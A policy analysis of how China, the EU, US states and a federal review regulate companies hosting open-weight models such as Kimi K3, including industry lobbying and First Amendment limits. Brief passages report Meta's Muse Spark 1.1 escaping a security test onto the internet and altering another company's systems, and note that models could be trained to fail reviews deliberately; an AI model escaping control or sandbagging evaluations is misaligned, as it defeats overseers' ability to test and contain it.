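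Enforcement in the EU will be slower against hosts than against developers. The AI Office supervises a system only if the company that provides it, or another in its group, also developed the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. National authorities therefore usually supervise a third-party host's chat page. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

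A host's security duties in Europe come mostly from other laws. The NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover. A company that rents out a shared model on demand probably counts as a cloud company, though the directive wasn't written with such hosts in mind. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires hosts of any size to secure personal data in prompts. Neither law requires a host to pass a review before it starts selling.

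### The three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing, so the law doesn't cover a company that only hosts a model or lightly fine-tunes someone else's. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

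California's SB 53 omits the customer checks that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required at computing clusters. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but this requirement does not cover customers' prompts.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended to follow California's approach, also applies to companies that train frontier models and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, places its main duties on large frontier developers, so it probably does not cover a company that only hosts models either.

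K3 may fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the same estimate that puts it over the EU's threshold at 16 trillion training tokens, it would need about 160 trillion to reach the American one. Unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of data or additional training, K3, which led Washington to consider restrictions, isn't a frontier model under California's law and doesn't make Moonshot a frontier developer.

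Amazon, Google and Microsoft may be frontier developers under SB 53 because of models they train, but the law's duties apply to their own models, not to the Chinese models in their catalogues.

California's AB 853 uses the term "hosting platform" for websites that offer model weights for download. From January 2027, it will forbid them from knowingly supplying systems that fail to put the required disclosures in the images, video or audio they generate. This affects Hugging Face as a download site, but a company that runs K3 and sells text is not a hosting platform under the law.

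Like hosts in Europe, American hosts still have to follow general data-security laws. New York's SHIELD Act, for example, requires reasonable safeguards for certain private information about the state's residents, and all 50 states require companies to report some data breaches. These laws mostly protect identity numbers, financial accounts and passwords. If an intruder stole only the small software firm's source code, they might not require the host to tell anybody, although its contract with the firm might.

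### One host in all these places

Suppose a host with 60 employees and $16 million in annual revenue serves unmodified K3 through an API and a public chat page. It is too small to need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and it has a Chinese subsidiary because it could not serve the public in China from abroad. Suppose also that Moonshot has already filed K3 there.

| | China | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
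|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Registration, or a full filing if the local office requires it | None | None |
| Testing K3 | Content tests if it needs a full filing | None, as this falls on Moonshot | None |
| Checking customers' identities | Required | Not required by the AI Act | Not required by the three AI laws |
| Acting on misuse | Block illegal content, act against users and report | No general duty to monitor under the AI Act | No duty under the three AI laws |
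| Labelling | Label AI-generated content | Tell users of the chat page that it is AI and mark its output | None under the three AI laws |
| Protecting customers' data | Graded security scheme, with regular outside assessments at higher levels | NIS2 and the GDPR | General data-security and breach laws |
| Guaranteeing that K3 has no backdoor | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Altering the model would affect the host's duties differently in each jurisdiction. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. If the host did the same to K3, it could sell the result in the United States without taking on new duties under the three state laws. In the EU the retraining would use far less computing than the one-third threshold, so Moonshot would probably remain the model's provider even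 though it no longer determined the model's behaviour. In China the host would need a new filing, and the retrained model would fail the tests unless the host added filters that undid the change.

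## The federal review of frontier models and the dispute over incumbents

The US government reviews some AI models before release, under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The review is voluntary and applies to developers rather than hosts. People who attended briefings on it say it excludes open-weight models. The review could still affect companies that host K3, because officials have considered ending the exemption, and some proposals for a stricter review would work only if hosts enforced them.

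### The June order and the August framework

In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model would not count just because it could help somebody make a dangerous biological virus.

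The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, who get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

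Officials completed the framework by August 1 and went through it with selected companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended the meeting or heard from those who did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

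The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using the section as a basis for licensing but does not limit their other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review has been voluntary in name only since then. Its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models.

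### The exemption for open models

According to Axios, the framework excludes open models and may not be interpreted as restricting them after release. Ramkumar describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open models made by American companies. The difference has had little effect so far because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review, but it would matter a great deal if the review became compulsory.

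The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew suggests that officials saw little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove after downloading a model. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the August meeting. Both explanations could be true, and the timing of the meetings doesn't show which mattered more.

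The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models. No decision was public by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to outsiders.

A developer can apparently avoid the review by deciding to publish its model's weights. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let it get onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the tests a closed model would face, since publishing the weights does not make the model safer.

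As reported, the definition also doesn't settle whether an American developer should submit a model that it launches as closed and opens soon afterward. Moonshot released K3 this way, selling access for 11 days before it published the weights.

### If the review applied to hosts

A review designed for an unreleased closed model would need many changes before it could apply to companies that host K3.

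| Part of the review | Developer of a closed model | Host of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | The developer has to provide it | Officials can download the weights themselves |
| A wait of up to 30 days | Nobody outside has the model yet | Self-hosters and foreign hosts already use it |
| Secure storage and access logs | Prevent theft of the weights | Can protect customers' prompts, but the weights are already public |
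| What testers would examine | The model's hacking ability | The host's version of the model, its filters and its security |
| Fixing a problem | One change reaches all users | Each host has to make its own change |
| If the model fails | The developer can keep it private | American hosts stop selling it, but the weights remain available |

A 30-day wait would have taken up about a third of the 88 days between the publication of K3's weights and the launch of K3.1 Pro. The government could avoid much of that delay by reviewing the model separately from its hosts. It could test K3's hacking ability once, as American and British testers did in July, and share the result with all 19 hosts. A reviewer could then check that each host was running the same file and protecting its customers' prompts. A host that had compressed or retrained the weights would need its version tested separately.

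Making each host pay to test the model would be unfair and wasteful. If a small host paid to have K3 examined and the model passed, its competitors could sell the same weights without paying, so they would have a reason to wait for somebody else to go first. If the government instead required each host to pay for the same test, 19 companies would pay for the same result.

The June order's sentence about licensing would probably not prevent any of this, because it covers the release and distribution of "new AI models", and a host sells the output of models that developers have already released. Congress, or an agency with the authority, could also act under a different law. The reported promise not to restrict released open models is a clearer obstacle, but officials can rewrite a voluntary framework without Congress.

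### The industry letter

The companies that opposed restrictions set out their case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24 that Nvidia put together. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for routine work. They also argue that customers who can move a model to another supplier are harder to lock in, which creates competition among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, as well as among developers.

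The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a published model and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find problems its developer missed. Relying on a few closed models would create a few points of failure, and outsiders might not notice when one failed.

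Most signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* have money at stake. The document had 25 signatories when Nvidia first published it and more than 200 by August. The longer list includes Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten and Groq, which charge customers to use open models, and CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power. Nvidia sells chips to many of these companies. Amazon and Google, which also signed, host both open and closed models, so they could make money whichever kind customers preferred.

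Many hosts signed the letter, but it does not discuss how hosts should protect their customers. Its warning against early restrictions on open models would presumably cover a ban on serving K3. But a rule requiring hosts to encrypt prompts or report intrusions would not restrict any model, and the signatories do not argue against one. An industry letter that Just Security quotes accepts "proportionate safeguards".

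OpenAI's position is less clear than its signature suggests. It signed days after the letter came out, when its absence had become news. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, had recently called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The worry is plausible for a company that spends billions on training and then competes with hosts that paid nothing towards it. But it concerns who recovers the cost of research and has no bearing on whether a host is secure.

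### Anthropic's reply and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in late July with a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for war or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the weights are published, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret.

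Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may be riskier in this respect because it is hard to monitor them or keep safeguards in place. But he does not think stopping American businesses from using open models would help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would instead limit China's access to chips, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

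His argument against a ban is weaker when applied to hosts, which he does not discuss. An American company that hosts K3 may be legitimate while some of its customers are criminals. Requiring hosts to monitor requests or close abusive accounts could therefore reduce misuse, even though banning ordinary businesses from using the model would not.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with K3 and has released no open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues, in the words of his headline, that the company just "wants to ban everything that makes them good". He thinks distillation is learning from another model, much as Anthropic's models learned from other people's books, and that calling it theft would damage American AI. He also compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet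 was built on. If Washington restricts open models, he expects developers to build on foreign tools instead.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had made a broader accusation in October 2025. He said that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that would serve its own interests, and that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, so he was not disinterested either.

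Both critics are right that some of Anthropic's proposals would help it commercially. The testing proposal fits their argument less well, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt most start-ups. Even so, the same test could affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer whose model narrowly failed could add a filter and monitor its users, but an open developer could not rely on either after releasing the weights. Testers who took this into account would probably block more open models than closed ones. The difference in risk might justify that, but it would put open developers at a disadvantage.

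### Testing as a condition of selling a model

MacCarthy argues that a review has no force unless the government can ban a model that fails. The usual objection is that criminals will download the model anyway. He replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people still obtain them, and that a ban would at least make a dangerous model inconvenient and disreputable.

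MacCarthy argues that anyone who wants a banned model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it at a cloud company like Amazon, and that American law can reach both. Hosts would therefore have to enforce a decision about the developer's model.

MacCarthy overstates how much control this would give the government. People who had already downloaded K3 could share it privately, and Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope also distribute open models. An attacker could rent chips abroad. MacCarthy recognises that foreign companies are the real difficulty, and proposes cooperating with China on a few shared dangers. He thinks Beijing would have a reason to take part if safety tests were a condition of selling models in the United States. Moonshot could lose revenue, since its licence requires large hosts to make agreements with it, but nobody outside the company knows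 how much those agreements earn.

Just Security proposes a similar condition, under which any model, Chinese or American, could enter the US market after passing tests on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. It adds that the government could remove a model from the market if later tests found a problem. It argues that this would be fair to Chinese developers because China already requires American developers to pass Chinese tests before serving the Chinese public. It would prefer that a neutral international agency eventually do the testing.

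Withdrawing K3 from the market would work only if every American host obeyed. The proposal therefore needs to give hosts some duties, such as registering with the government so that officials know whom to notify. Neither article says how a host should protect prompts or whether it should identify its customers. Both outlets publish commentary rather than sell AI, so they have no evident commercial stake in which models customers choose.

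### A trade for American open models

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes giving customers better alternatives to Chinese models. The leading American developers want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competitors cooperate against security threats and distillation without risking a lawsuit. The think tank recommends granting it only to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

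Hosts are central to this proposal. The institute points out that anyone with servers can sell an open model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and that competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Customers would gain even if they never downloaded a model. The institute doesn't sell AI, but the hosts it names would profit from having more free models to sell.

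A public schedule could also help small hosts such as Umans, which had no early access to K3. If everybody knew the month an American model would appear, a small host could arrange chips and staff as early as its larger competitors. But developers would also have to stop giving favoured partners the technical details weeks ahead.

The bargain depends on how much the developers value the legal protection. A company that thinks its old models are still worth billions might forgo it. Another might release a model well behind K3, which would meet the promised schedule without giving K3's customers a reason to switch. The institute's condition that releases be "capable" would need a measurable definition, perhaps a limit on how far a release could lag behind the developer's best closed model.

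The risk evaluation would examine only the model, so the trade would complement a review of hosts without replacing it. The trade would also make such a review less painful for hosts, because a host that lost permission to serve K3 would have something else to sell.

### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

The letter's strongest argument on security is about software. Suppose an open model can find a flaw in a hospital's records system. An attacker can use the flaw only until somebody fixes it, while the company that makes the system can fix it for all its customers at once. The company also has the source code and can run the model on each new version before selling it. If defenders are organised and quick, equal access to the model may therefore leave them better off.

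Hospitals do not always install the fix quickly, however, and an attacker needs only one that has not. The best example of an open model helping defenders is still Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate its July intrusion after a closed model refused. The benefit was real, but this is only one case, and a closed service with looser filters for verified defenders might have helped just as much. The evidence that open models help attackers includes the attacks on South Korean banks and the British warning about cheap open models. Both attackers and defenders use open models, but nobody has measured which side gains more.

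Open models lag behind closed ones, which makes the problem more manageable. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and argues that it gives people time to see a danger coming and prepare for it.

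If the government used its full 30 days under the June order, it would have at least five to eight months between first seeing a closed model and facing an open one of similar ability. That is enough time to fix many important programs, if defenders use it. The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share the flaws they find and coordinate fixes. But this supports giving defenders early access to closed models. Early access makes open models less dangerous, but it does not show that openness itself favours defence, and the argument would fail if open models caught up.

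Biology may be worse for defenders. Amodei fears that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A lead of four to seven months would not have been enough to develop Covid-19 vaccines. The first US authorisation came eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and making and distributing enough doses took longer.

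MacCarthy gives an example that also involves biology. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it gave him instructions. This doesn't show that the instructions would have worked or gone beyond what a library could provide. To find that out, testers would have to compare how far people get with and without the model. Amodei is right that testers should settle the matter this way before release, and the letter's signatories also say they want rigorous evaluation.

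Whether rules for hosts favour attackers or defenders depends on the kind of rule. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so restrictions on hosts would not have stopped the company, but a small hospital without such machines would need a host. If the government delayed K3 at American hosts for 30 days, the hospital's security team would have to wait, while an attacker with a rented server could start at once. Filters and account checks would be more likely to favour defenders because they would not impose that wait.

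### Whether review protects incumbents

So far the federal review has mostly burdened the leading developers. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely, and a full review could take a month. Developers of open models have faced no such delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The review slows OpenAI and Anthropic but not their cheapest competitors, which is evidence against the claim that the two companies captured the process.

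They may still benefit indirectly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller and open developers worry customers will prefer closed models because the government has approved them. A bank's lawyers might well ask why the bank chose a model that no official had examined. Some open developers might therefore want to take part in the review, but Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. No public sales figures show whether customers have started to treat the review as an endorsement.

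A company's lobbying for a rule is weak evidence about the rule's effects. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing of frontier developers and for export controls. Their lobbying is a good reason to examine their proposals closely. But Nvidia, Together AI and Fireworks also lobby for rules that would increase their sales, and the letter's arguments about competition may still be correct.

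A security review of hosts would mainly benefit hyperscalers, not the companies that critics of Anthropic have in mind, because it would raise a small host's prices far more than a large one's. Amazon could sell K3's former customers another open model or Anthropic's Claude, while a specialised host that sold only open models would lose those customers altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain if having fewer, larger hosts raised the price of open models.

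One way to tell a security rule from protectionism is to check whether it covers closed services with the same problem. Intruders would find prompts sent to OpenAI or Anthropic as valuable as those sent to K3's hosts, so a rule about leaks should apply to both. A rule that covered only hosts of open models would raise the price of one kind of service without protecting the customers of the other. Regulators have a better reason to single out hosts in a rule about backdoors or altered weights, since hosts run files that somebody else made.

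### Secret criteria as a separate advantage

Companies that know the framework's rules have an advantage over those that don't, even if compliance costs nothing. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration treats the threshold for covered models as classified, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Smaller and open developers had generally been absent from the conversations in which officials explained it.

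Suppose a similar review covered hosts, and two equally large and careful hosts planned to sell the next Kimi model. Both face the same 30-day wait, but only one knows the review's criteria. The four B300 servers that Umans recommends for basic production rent for about $253,000 a month. The host that knows the criteria expects the wait and delays renting the servers. Its competitor rents them, learns of the wait on launch day and loses the month's rent.

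A subsidy would help a small host pay for an assessment, but the host still would not know what the assessor was looking for. The government could fix this by publishing the criteria, at almost no expense. Publication would also help customers and courts check whether officials had treated two companies alike. The Center for American Progress gives the example of the government secretly giving one political party early access to the best models before an election and denying it to the other. Officials could similarly tell one hosting company that it was a trusted partner and tell its competitor nothing.

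Some secrecy about the review is defensible. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid the review. Publishing a detailed benchmark might also show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most useful. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

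The case for secrecy is weaker for published weights than for a model still in development. K3's existence is not a trade secret, and American and British testers have already published how well it hacks. A government could therefore keep its test questions classified while publishing the list of covered open models, the deadlines and the duties of hosts. A host of any size could then look up whether the rule applied to it.

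Some members of Congress want more than publication. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, criticises the Commerce Department and Anthropic for negotiating the return of Fable and Mythos out of public view. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, where she says outsiders could see and question it. Such an agency could still exclude small hosts from its meetings, though excluding them from its rules would be harder.

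### Free speech and a licence for hosts

The First Amendment's protection of speech could limit any American system that required companies to get permission for a model. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Lawfare recounts the closest precedent, in which the State Department refused the mathematician Daniel Bernstein permission to publish an encryption program. A federal court held in the 1990s that his source code was speech, partly because people can read a programming language. Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way, which makes them look more like instructions to a machine.

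Legal writers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that it should not. Another Lawfare article replies that language models are made from human expression and produce more of it, so courts should treat them as "pure speech" and examine restrictions very strictly. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

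Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the government must go to court if it wants to stop the film, and the court must rule promptly. In later cases, the Court added that officials need clear standards, so that they can't refuse applicants they dislike and invent a reason afterwards.

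These protections would suit a licence to publish weights quite well. The government would have, say, 30 days to examine a model, and would then have to persuade a judge that publication was dangerous or allow it. If the government did nothing, the developer could publish. Developers would know the deadline in advance, and officials could not block an unwelcome model by never reaching a decision.

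They apply to hosting only in part, because a host's licence could depend on its security rather than on the content its models produce. A rule requiring encrypted logs applies whatever the model's output, much as a fire code applies to a newspaper's building. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks, the Supreme Court held that permit systems that do not depend on content do not need all the *Freedman* protections, but still need adequate standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. A licence based only on a host's security could probably meet that lower requirement.

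A rule that stopped hosts from serving models that repeat Communist Party talking points would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment, since it would depend on what a model says. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on the same right to receive information to argue that the Constitution protects AI's answers regardless of their source. On that view, K3's American customers would have a right to receive its answers even if Moonshot and the weights had no rights.

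Salib takes a middle position. He argues that an AI's answers are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But he thinks people use AI to speak and listen, as they use loudspeakers, and that courts should examine rules on such tools, though less strictly than direct censorship. This description fits hosting better than publication, since a host mainly provides access to the tool. Mark and Scher (2025) reach a stricter conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*. They doubt that weights are protected, but still classify government limits on open releases or API access as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it takes place.

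Customer checks raise a further problem if they deter people from asking K3 about Chinese politics, because the Court had a similar concern about the letters to the post office. But the Court has allowed some identity checks, including a Texas law it upheld in 2025 that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. A host rule would be easier to defend if it required identification only for large volumes or hacking tools.

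The government would also need a good reason for treating foreign models differently. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, it relied on the danger that China would collect data about the app's 170 million American users. A host in Virginia can run K3 without sending Moonshot any data, so that danger would not justify closing the host down. The risk of a hidden backdoor in the model might justify it, but the government would have to explain why scans and monitoring were not enough.

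None of these protections helps much if a company complies before there is an order to challenge. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so it had no formal refusal to challenge in court. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, which might help a host that could show officials had threatened it. But a small host that received a worrying call about K3 would have to keep evidence of the threat, pay for a lawsuit and persuade a court that serving the model was speech, when it could simply remove K3 the same day.
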